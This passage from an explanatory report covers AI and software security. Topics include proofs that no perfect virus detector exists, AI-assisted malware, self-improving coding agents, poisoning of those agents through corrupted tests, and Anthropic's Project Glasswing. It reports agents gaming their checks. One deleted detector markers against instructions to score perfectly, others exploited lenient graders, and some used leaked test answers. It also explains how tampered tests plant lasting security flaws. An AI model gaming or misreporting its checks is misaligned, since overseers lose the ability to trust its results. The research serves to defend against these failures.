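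4. If the detector answers "virus", the program never spreads, so the answer is wrong.
5. If the detector answers "not a virus", the program spreads, so the answer is wrong again.
6. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist.

A faster computer or a cleverer detector would not help, because the proof assumes nothing about how the detector works.

Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* gives a proof that does not need the program in this one, which may look like a trick that nobody would meet in practice. It starts from Alan Turing's result of the 1930s that no program can always determine whether another program will finish or run forever. Someone could take any program, stop it from changing real files, and add an instruction to spread once it has finished. The modified program is a virus only if the original finishes, so a perfect virus detector could always determine whether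 a program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

For example, the original program might search the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stop when it finds one. A detector would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether the combined program ever spreads. Similar proofs apply to almost any other harmful behavior.

Cohen also proved that no tool can always determine whether two versions of a program do the same thing. If such a tool existed, somebody could write two versions that both run it on the pair. They would produce different output if the tool found them equivalent and behave identically if it found them different, so its answer would be wrong either way. A reviewer therefore can't count on a tool to confirm that a rewritten program still does what the reviewed one did.

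### What the proof leaves possible

The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every program. Cohen pointed out that defenders can build a detector for any particular virus, and that attackers can write a virus to evade any particular detector. Makers of virus scanners accept some missed viruses and false alarms, and try to keep both at a tolerable level.

A scanner's small error rate matters more when a program changes often. If the scanner catches 99 percent of harmful versions and its errors are independent, each harmful version has a 1 percent chance of getting through. After 100 harmful versions, the chance that at least one has got through is about 63 percent.

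A company can avoid some of the problem by restricting what the agent may write. Evans notes that a program always finishes if it cannot jump back to earlier instructions. A checker can determine things about such simple programs that it could not determine about programs in general. The wholesaler's agent might write only a list of rules for reading order forms, but it could not then solve problems that need a full programming language.

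Another option is to limit the size of the changes. If the agent can adjust only three settings with ten possible values each, there are 1,000 versions, and the company can test them all in advance. Every real computer also has a finite number of possible states because its memory is finite, but even 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits, which is too many to test.

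The company can also check what the program does while it runs. A guard that blocks every attempt to open the customer database does not have to predict the program's behavior, and it works no matter how often the program has changed. Evans sees no theoretical reason why such monitoring could not be perfect, but it is hard to define harmful behavior precisely without also blocking useful work.

Cohen was pessimistic about judging programs by their behavior. He gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. A compiler that produces a new version of itself is a virus by his definition, although nobody objects to it. An agent that writes an improved copy of itself would also be one. A guard can enforce an exact rule about a database, but it cannot always tell whether a permitted action, such as writing a new version of the agent, will do harm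 later.

### Malware that rewrites itself

Many scanners detect malware by matching known code, so a malicious program that changes its code can be harder to catch. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, describes PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code to avoid detection. Its author had switched off the self-update function, and the program could not compromise a device or network. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. Cohen had already described viruses that vary their own copies in 1984, so this kind of evasion does not require AI. The group's next report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), described HONESTCUE, a program that has a model write code for a later stage of an attack but does not rewrite itself. It was probably still a proof of concept, and Google had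 seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from such experiments. In May 2026, the group still called the use of AI to disguise malware "often experimental". In September, TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) described CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries several models before choosing its next action. Using models to choose actions, like using them to rewrite code, makes a program's behavior harder to predict from its text. Markovic (2026), in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, reported that the security group Cisco Talos had an open-source framework for finding malware that uses AI.

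### The self-improvement cycle

Researchers also build agents that rewrite their own code to get better at their work. Such an agent attempts some tasks, receives a score, and then proposes a change to its code. The system tests the new version and keeps or discards it.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming system that changes itself. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues relied on tests instead.

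The system starts with one agent, made up of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model stays the same, and only the code around it changes. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent studies records of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.

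The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It does not have to outperform its parent, because a change that lowers the score may make later improvements possible. The best agent's lineage included two such drops in score.

On SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. For example, the agents had learned to replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best one. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the rounds with a fixed agent making all the changes, progress soon slowed.

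The Polyglot result shows why the score from inside such a cycle can be too high. On the 50 tasks that the system used during the run, the best agent solved 38 percent, compared with 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The original agent's score was almost the same on both, at 14.0 and 14.2 percent. With 50 tasks, the standard error for an agent that really solves 30.7 percent is

√(0.307 × 0.693 / 50) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points

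The top scorer among many agents therefore probably owes part of its score to luck. Still, most of the improvement was real. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of the tasks in Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its development, about twice as many as the original agent.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored their changes and kept a full record of their lineage for review. The agents could not alter the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive. The researchers found no harmful behavior but warned that changes made only to raise a benchmark score could introduce vulnerabilities by accident.

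### An agent that removed the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same system to correct a fault in the model. During long tasks, the model sometimes reported using a tool it had not used and invented the results. The researchers detected these false reports with special markers in the agent's records and gave each new agent a score of up to 2.

One agent got a perfect score after only two changes. It had removed the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing even though the model could still invent results. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, but a company that chose by score alone would have picked the agent that cheated.

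The researchers hid the scoring code from the agents, which cheated more often when the code was visible. But the hidden code relied on markers produced by code the agents could edit. A reliable check must hide its rules from the agent and also use evidence that the agent cannot alter.

Newer systems can change more of themselves, or do it faster. *Live-SWE-Agent*, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), develops its own tools while working on a task, which leaves no natural pause for a review. In other systems, the agent can also revise the procedure it uses to make improvements. Pu, Gao and colleagues warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that such a revision can invalidate earlier checks. Approval of the old procedure is little evidence that the new one is sound, especially if the agent can change how the system tests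 versions or restores earlier ones.

### Agents that write their own tests

Zhang and colleagues had ready-made benchmarks, but none exists for the wholesaler's order forms. People could write new tests after every change, but it is easier to let the agent write them, and then the agent controls both the program and the tests used to evaluate it.

In July 2026, Guo, Cao and colleagues had seven language models write programs that play five Atari video games (*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*). Each run lasted ten rounds. In every round, the model read its current program, the feedback and the results of its own tests, then submitted a new program and new tests.

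The researchers measured each final program's real performance separately, over 30 complete games. The models never saw these games or their results. Conditions also differed from those the models knew about (the game sometimes repeated the previous move, for example), so a program that worked only under ideal conditions would do badly.

In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of these programs played worse than random moves would have. The programs from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got perfect scores on its own tests for all five games, yet its Seaquest program scored no points and its Pong program lost by the maximum 21 points.

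Some models never found a good way to play, and the tests they wrote did not reveal this. Others found one and later overwrote it. In one run of the game Breakout, a program written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while passing nearly all its own tests throughout. These failures can happen without any intention to cheat, because a model that misunderstands the game can make the same mistake in the program and in the tests.

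Guo and colleagues report that weaker models tended to destroy useful strategies, while stronger ones were more stable but still misjudged the real conditions. Their Breakout results only partly fit this description. In a comparison of four models, GPT-5.5's programs lost an average of 9.5 points from a peak of 17, while DeepSeek's lost 5.8 from a peak of 18. A capable model may therefore need outside checks as much as a weak one.

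### A hidden test

Stricter rules for the models' own tests did not solve the problem. In one condition, models could only make their tests tougher, though a tougher test can still measure the wrong thing. In another, the tests had to show that the new program beat a trivial one. With either rule, four of the six models in the main Breakout comparison did worse than with no rule.

Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on any check that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance of rejecting a harmless change and β the chance of accepting a harmful one. Then

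α + β ≥ 1 − TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability between harmless and harmful changes for anything the check could observe. Suppose the only evidence is whether the agent's tests pass, and that 98 percent of harmless changes pass and 95 percent of harmful ones do. TV is then 0.03, so the two error rates add up to at least 97 percent. A check that rejects just 5 percent of harmless changes has to accept at least 92 percent of harmful ones. Better use of the same evidence cannot improve on this, but new evidence can.

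Their remedy, called SEAL, supplies it with a hidden test. The agent still writes its own tests, but the system also plays the new program and the current one under conditions that the agent cannot see or change. It accepts the new program if

c ≥ b − δ

where c is the new program's score, b is the current program's score and δ is a margin for chance variation. Otherwise it restores both the old program and the old tests. The agent learns only whether the system accepted the change, so it cannot use the score as a target.

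This table gives the average Breakout results over three runs. Random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5.

| Model | Score on own tests, without SEAL | Real score without SEAL | Real score with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.94 | 9.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.91 | 7.9 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.77 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.99 | 19.1 | 35.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.00 | 5.4 | 20.9 |
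| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 7.4 | 15.2 |

All six models improved, but the results came from only three runs and varied a lot. Doubao's three scores with SEAL spanned 52 points. In 12 comparisons on other games, SEAL raised the score in nine, made no difference in two and lowered it slightly in one. Keeping the hidden test's scores secret also seems to matter, since Doubao's Breakout average was only 12.7 when the researchers revealed them.

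Part of the benefit comes from being able to go back to an earlier version. Guo and colleagues also tried a gate that restored the old program when the new one failed the agent's own tests. With four models and an equal number of proposed changes, the average score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with this gate and 15.4 with SEAL. The gate achieved about 80 percent of SEAL's improvement without any outside evidence. In the main comparison, which did not equalize the number of proposals, SEAL scored higher than the gate with all five models for which both had results.

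SEAL can also let a program get worse gradually, because it compares each version only with the one before. If it allowed a 10 percent loss each time, ten such losses could reduce a score of 20 to about 7. The hidden test can be wrong too. In a longer run with DeepSeek's model, SEAL accepted a program that raised the hidden-test score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered real performance from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected all 19 later proposals, which prevented further losses.

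*who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), an article from the University of Cambridge, observes that self-improving systems eventually stop getting better, at a point that depends partly on how well they measure improvement. The measure also has to cover security. A hidden test of the wholesaler's agent might count only how many orders it reads correctly, so a version that read them all correctly but exposed the customer database would pass. The company would need separate security tests, and it would have to protect them from outsiders as well as from the agent, since contaminated test material can corrupt an agent that is not trying to cheat.

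## Self-improving coding agents corrupted through their tests

Tampered tests can do lasting damage to a self-improving agent because each version of the agent writes the next. Programmers knew of a similar problem with compilers long before language models existed.

### Thompson's compiler

A compiler turns readable source code into a program that a computer can run. The compiler for the language C is itself written in C, so programmers use the old version to translate the new one. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) explains how a flaw can survive in such a compiler even when its source code is clean.

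Thompson first changed the compiler to add a second password, which he knew, whenever it translated the Unix operating system's login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have become suspicious, so he made a second change that caused the compiler to detect when it was translating its own source and put both changes into the new version. After that, he could delete both from the source. Every compiler built with the altered one still added the password, and nothing in the source revealed it.

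He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and that no amount of checking the source code would help. Hardly anyone can write all their own software, and he suggested in the lecture's subtitle that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote it.

David A. Wheeler reports in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson tried this on other people, though Thompson never released the altered compiler publicly. A bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time its users recompiled it, and they experimented with this oddity until the alteration stopped copying itself. Thompson was not sure they ever realized what was happening. A simpler attack did much more harm in 2015, when developers used a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming software that put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone apps.

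Wheeler also developed a defense. A programmer translates the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, then uses the result to translate the source again. If the suspect compiler matches its source, the final file is bit-for-bit identical to the suspect compiler. An attacker would have to compromise both compilers to avoid detection. The method shows only that the compiler matches its source, so somebody still has to read the source.

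It also works only if the compiler always produces the same output from the same input, which an agent built on a language model usually doesn't do. If such an agent improves itself twice from the same starting point, it can write two different successors, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone tampered with either.

### Clean and corrupted test sets

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, investigated whether an attacker could plant a lasting flaw in a coding agent that modifies itself. They assumed that the agent starts out sound and that the attacker controls only the tests it uses to improve, not the original agent or the language model inside it. An attacker could gain this control if a team downloaded a public test set that the attacker had tampered with.

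Roesner and Kohno studied three research systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes new tools for itself. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, rewrites the instructions it works from, and a committee of three AI reviewers examines each change. The third system, from *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also rewrites its instructions and can revise the procedure by which it improves itself, but in the main experiments it could not change how it selected or scored new versions. Roesner and Kohno know of no software in use that any of these agents wrote.

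The main experiment concerned certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity. A program that fetches data over a secure connection should check the site's certificate. If the veterinary wholesaler's ordering program skipped this check, someone who controlled the network between it and a supplier could pose as the supplier and read or change the orders.

Roesner and Kohno made two sets of five programming tasks, one clean and one corrupted to encourage code without the check. They let each agent improve itself on one set for 4 to 12 rounds. Then they gave it ten new tasks, three times each. These tasks were neutral, meaning they neither required nor hinted at the flaw. The table gives the number of flawed solutions out of 30 for each run.

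| Agent | Model | After corrupted tests | After clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered by the researchers | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered by the researchers | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered by the researchers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | no runs reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
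| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | no runs reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

The eight clean runs produced 240 solutions without the flaw, so the corrupted tests almost certainly caused it. The attack's success rate is much less certain. Every run ended with either 0 or 30 flawed solutions, so the 30 solutions in a run are not independent evidence, and the rate has to be estimated from the number of runs, usually two. Even if the true success rate were 22 percent, two runs would both succeed about one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05).

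The flaw also spread to tasks that were mainly about something else, such as installing a software package or finding a city's coordinates. Roesner and Kohno tested two wordings of these tasks, and the seven corrupted agents left out the check in 101 of 105 solutions with one wording and 92 of 105 with the other. The solutions still did what the tasks asked, so a customer who tested only whether the program worked would have found nothing wrong.

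### Where the corruption failed

The original Darwin Gödel Machine did not develop the flaw in preliminary experiments. Roesner and Kohno got its results in the table only after rewriting part of the instructions that guide its improvements, a change their imagined attacker could not have made. SICA and Hyperagents did not need this change.

Even the altered Darwin Gödel Machine was vulnerable with only one of three models. In one of two runs with gpt-oss-120b, it wrote a tool that skipped the certificate check by default, but it never used the tool. With Sonnet 4.5, it wrote one tool that tried to solve the certificate problem safely and another that skipped the check only on request.

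Some other combinations failed because the model was too weak to improve the agent. Gpt-oss-120b could not run SICA's improvement cycle, and none of the three open-weight models the researchers tried could run Hyperagents' cycle. These failures are not evidence that these combinations resist corruption, since a better model might make the agent both more useful and easier to corrupt.

The results also depended on the kind of flaw. Roesner and Kohno began with five kinds and dropped three after preliminary tests. In some cases the agent proposed a safe tool even after seeing flawed code. In two combinations of flaw and model, the unmodified agent already introduced the flaw in most of its solutions to the clean tasks (6 of 10 and 8 of 10). An attacker would gain little by corrupting such an agent, but its users would already be at risk.

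The fourth kind was a backdoor, a hidden feature that gives data to anyone who knows how to request it. Only one of nine runs with corrupted tests produced an agent that added the backdoor to neutral programs, which it did in 12 of 30 solutions. Most of that agent's other programs were too badly formed to run. In their four rounds, SICA and Hyperagents wrote no instruction to add the backdoor.

Roesner and Kohno later tried two more flaws, with one run per agent. One was failing to verify the digital signature on data, which lets an attacker forge the data. The altered Darwin Gödel Machine made this mistake in 43 of 48 neutral solutions, Hyperagents in 35 and SICA in 15. The other flaw, an unsafe way of reading configuration files, appeared in all 30 of the Darwin Gödel Machine's solutions. Hyperagents used a less dangerous version in 23 and SICA in 9. The original agents made neither mistake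 on these tasks.

The experiments used small test sets devoted entirely to one flaw. A team would more likely download a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, and nobody has shown whether a few corrupted tasks would be enough to corrupt the agent.

### What the failures suggest about design

Zhang and colleagues originally instructed the Darwin Gödel Machine to favor improvements that help with programming in general over ones that fit a particular task. They wanted to stop the agent from specializing too much in its benchmark, not to keep attackers out, but Roesner and Kohno think the instructions also made their attack harder. An agent that learns habits from five odd tasks and applies them everywhere writes poor and insecure code, so the same precaution can serve both purposes.

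The comparison between agents supports this only in part. Sonnet 4.5 wrote no flawed solutions in the altered Darwin Gödel Machine but 90 out of 90 in the other two agents, so the design around a model clearly matters. But the agents differ in several ways, including whether they write tools or instructions, and the researchers did not vary these features one at a time.

None of the three systems explicitly told its agent to consider security when improving itself. Roesner and Kohno suggest adding such guidance, along with a permanent set of internal tests that rewards secure code regardless of what an outside benchmark rewards. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the general problem. If a system doesn't account for a relevant constraint when selecting new versions, it can keep a change that was safe only under earlier conditions, such as a shortcut that is harmless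 in a test but can be dangerous on the internet.

### Improvement on clean tests

A team that discovered the tampering might replace the corrupted tests and let the agent keep improving. Roesner and Kohno tried this with one corrupted agent of each kind for another four to ten rounds. The table shows how many of 30 neutral solutions were still flawed afterwards.

| Tests used for further improvement | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | SICA | Hyperagents |
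|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted tests again, for comparison | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean tests | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security benchmark with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests written to remove this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Later clean tests did not remove the flaw because they did not penalize it. The agents kept a flawed instruction or tool that had once raised their score, whereas Thompson's compiler reinserted its flaw each time it was recompiled.

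The security benchmark failed because its certificate task differed enough from the neutral tasks that the agent often passed without using the flawed tool or instruction. The agent then went back to writing flawed code on the neutral tasks.

Tests aimed at the particular flaw worked much better, but only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA narrowed it to certain situations, so it could still affect other work. The Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool beside the flawed one and sometimes still used the flawed one. A defender has to know the flaw to write such tests, and could then also search the agent's files and delete the instruction by hand.

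### Reviewers, warnings and scanners

SICA's review committee stopped none of the harmful changes. In the runs with Qwen's model, all three reviewers supported dropping the certificate check everywhere, and their objections were about complexity and testing. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the part of the agent that proposes changes called the new behavior a "security anti-pattern" and suggested restricting it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording and the harmful instruction stayed unchanged.

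Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer with instructions to veto anything insecure. In the first round, it approved the change on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and half of the neutral solutions were flawed. In the second round, it required safer code, and all the solutions were safe. One short run is little evidence, but it suggests that a security reviewer can help and that test scores can influence its decisions. The researchers propose a veto that the system enforces regardless of the score.

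A more capable model is not a reliable defense either. Before the researchers fixed a leak, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes found and used hidden test answers in a project's history, which made it easier to corrupt. The Hyperagents team confirmed the leak and the fix.

Mentioning security in a task's names prevented the signature flaw in every solution, but some agents still skipped the certificate check. Hyperagents skipped it even when the requested function's name contained the word "secure".

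Ordinary code scanning looks more promising for this flaw because these agents stored their harmful instructions and tools in files that people and programs can read, unlike Thompson's change, which left no trace in the source. Roesner and Kohno expect existing scanners to spot the missing check easily but did not measure this. Attackers could also look for flaws that are harder to recognize.

People can also supervise the changes. Roesner and Kohno cite another study in which even limited supervision, simulated by the researchers, substantially reduced the loss of safety during self-improvement.

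Stricter checks can make agents miss improvements even when nobody is attacking. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), an evaluation of self-improving agents, safeguards cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4 to 6.2 percent but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5 percent. The tests used to choose updates agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56 percent of the time. Failures were also concentrated in a few lines of descent, so the average score could rise while some agents became much worse.

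### Protections in the Infinity Machine

Some newer systems have built-in protections. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, October 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, describes an agent that searches for solutions to research problems and can also rewrite its own instructions and tools. The agent may propose changes to one part of its software, called the genome, but it cannot write to the other part, the kernel, which contains the graders, hidden test data, spending limits and records of earlier versions.

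The kernel checks every proposed change to the genome. It rejects any change that modifies the kernel or more than 12 files, and compares the rest with the current version on two groups of tasks. A change fails if it lowers the score on either group by more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, or raises the cost above 1.5 times that of the current version. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the change for a person to review, since such a large gain may mean that the agent has found a weakness in the grader. The operator can restore any earlier version.

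Ganesan's results show that much still depends on the grader. While working on research problems, the agents exploited lenient graders four times. One task was to build a very small AI model that could add numbers. An agent seemed to reduce the model from five adjustable numbers to one, but it had only moved the others where the grader didn't count them. The agent disclosed this when asked about risks, and the operator corrected the grader. In another case, an agent wrote in its notebook that it planned to exploit a gap in the scoring.

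A mistake in one grader escaped every check. In one run, an agent chose the problem and wrote the grader itself. The aim was to build a sorting procedure for 31 items with as few comparisons as possible, and the best known procedure used 180. The agent accidentally reversed the scale, so the score for a procedure with n comparisons was

(n − 175) / (186 − 175)

The grader's scoring was reversed, so procedures that used more comparisons scored higher. A poor procedure with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.45, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.36. The kernel had checked that the grader counted comparisons correctly, but not that fewer comparisons earned a higher score. A second agent tried to cheat the grader with 23 files and failed every time, but it also missed the reversal. No agent found a procedure with 179 comparisons, but if one had, the system would have judged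 it worse than the existing record and left it out of the final report.

The protections for self-modification have barely been tested in practice. Only one update that the system wrote for itself reached the full set of checks. It raised the score from 0.927 to 0.944 on one group of tasks and left it at 1.000 on the other, but the kernel rejected it because it doubled the cost. The gain was far too small to trigger human review, and there was no accepted update to undo. All the system's research results came from its original genome.

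Ganesan also did not test the system against corrupted tests. A grader that the agent can't edit stops it from changing its own marks, but Roesner and Kohno's attacker corrupts the tests before the agent sees them, so a protected grader would still reward the flaw. The five tasks used to check the Infinity Machine's updates might not reveal it either, because they were ordinary programming exercises, such as reading a data file and packing items into bins. A harmful change that raised the score by 0.2 would also stay below the threshold for human review.

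Ganesan saw no agent try to read hidden data or escape its isolated environment, but he did not search the records systematically for such attempts.

Restoring an earlier version helps only if the company knows which version was sound. In SICA and Hyperagents, the harmful instruction appeared within the first three rounds, so restoring a version from before then would have discarded most of the later improvements. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026), a paper on such systems, also warns that restoring a version undoes only the effects that the recovery system covers. If the wholesaler restored its agent after a month, the ordering programs it had written in the meantime would still connect to suppliers without checking who they were.

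## Project Glasswing: giving a strong model to defenders first

Flaws like the missing certificate check can stay in a program for years because nobody with the right skills has time to look for them. An AI model can do some of this work, but attackers can use the same model to find flaws too. In April 2026, Anthropic therefore gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations that maintain important software instead of releasing it to the public.

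### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA had already tested whether AI systems could find and repair software flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to August 2025. Teams built systems that searched widely used open-source programs for flaws and wrote patches without human help. The organizers planted flaws in the programs so they could score the results.

In the final, the seven teams' systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 unplanted flaws and wrote patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. This is not the cost per working patch, because a system could spend money on a task and find nothing.

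A patch earned points if it removed the flaw and the program still worked. In a real project, the program's maintainers also have to accept and release the patch.

### What Mythos Preview could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's own tests, in which the model had to write exploits for Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The test version of the browser lacked some of Firefox's protections, so the exploits would have done less harm to an ordinary user.

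The model also found old flaws that people and automated tests had missed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

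Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, which suggests that other companies' models would gain it too. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites the jump in the model's ability to write exploits as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

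Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

This bears directly on the skill barrier, but it is an anecdote. Anthropic does not report how many engineers tried, how often the model failed or which software they chose. The lack of a control group matters less than usual, since hardly any untrained person could write such an exploit overnight without AI. But unlike the novices in the RAND trial, the engineers were not beginners. They worked at the company that built the model and had colleagues who could tell them whether an exploit was real. They also did not have to use the exploit against a company and avoid detection.

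### Who got access

Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 partners. Nine are technology companies: Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They were to search their own and open-source software for flaws and run penetration tests on their systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in model use and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

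OpenAI was preparing to give a similar model to a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In June, Anthropic began expanding Project Glasswing from about 50 organizations to roughly 200, as Tolomia reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026).

### The British tests

AISI, which evaluates new models, independently tested Mythos Preview. The model solved expert-level capture-the-flag exercises 73 percent of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had solved any exercises at that level before April 2025.

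AISI also tested models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The Decoder reports that the network has about 20 machines in four sections and that the model starts without any passwords. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete the attack on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test did not show how well it could attack the equipment.

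AISI later reported that a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, AISI first reported that it completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and later reported 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together, because a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

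Neither network had active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The two OpenAI models went further in December by beating AISI's hardened network. Success rates may also count runs that used shortcuts the testers did not intend, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

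### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Anthropic published its first results on May 22 in a progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

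Outsiders cannot check the total of 10,000 because most of it concerns the partners' own software. More information is available about open-source programs, which Anthropic searched itself. Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, recorded what Anthropic's public dashboard showed in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on November 2. The November figures cover all Claude models.

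| Open-source programs | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 a week, maintainers would need almost four years to patch them, even if Anthropic reported no new ones.

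The number of dangerous flaws still waiting is smaller than this, because some of the unchecked reports are probably mistaken, some flaws are minor, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 reported flaws that the model rated as serious. About 91 percent were real, but only 69 percent of the real ones were serious. In a smaller sample in April, reviewers had given exactly the same severity rating as the model 89 percent of the time.

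Maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them, so counting fixes as a share of all findings makes the project look less successful. VulnCheck, a security company, used this measure and got 0.8 percent five months after the launch. In November, 12 percent of reported flaws had been fixed, which is still low.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier was suspicious for other reasons. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic has published hashes for the findings it has reported or plans to report, so that people can later confirm that the details have not changed. But a hash does not show that a flaw is real, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes some of their claims hard to verify.

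Schneier also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Carlini and colleagues had found serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked" with Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. Mozilla's results favor Mythos Preview, but Mozilla tested the two models on different versions of Firefox and may have searched harder the second time. The evidence that Mythos Preview outperforms Opus 4.6 is much stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws.

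### Why repair is slower than discovery

Before Anthropic reports a flaw, a reviewer normally reproduces it, judges how serious it is, checks for an existing fix and writes a report. The maintainer then has to understand the problem, write a patch that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a large number of poor AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch.

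Faster discovery can even reduce the number of repairs. In an invented example, the program behind the veterinary wholesaler's website has a small team of maintainers who can spend 50 working days a month on security. They need one day to check a report and four to write and test a patch. If they receive ten reports a month, all real, they spend 10 days checking and 40 days patching, and keep up.

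Then an AI model raises the number of reports to 50 a month, again all real.

| What happens | Days spent checking | Flaws repaired in a month | Left over each month |
|---|---|---|---|
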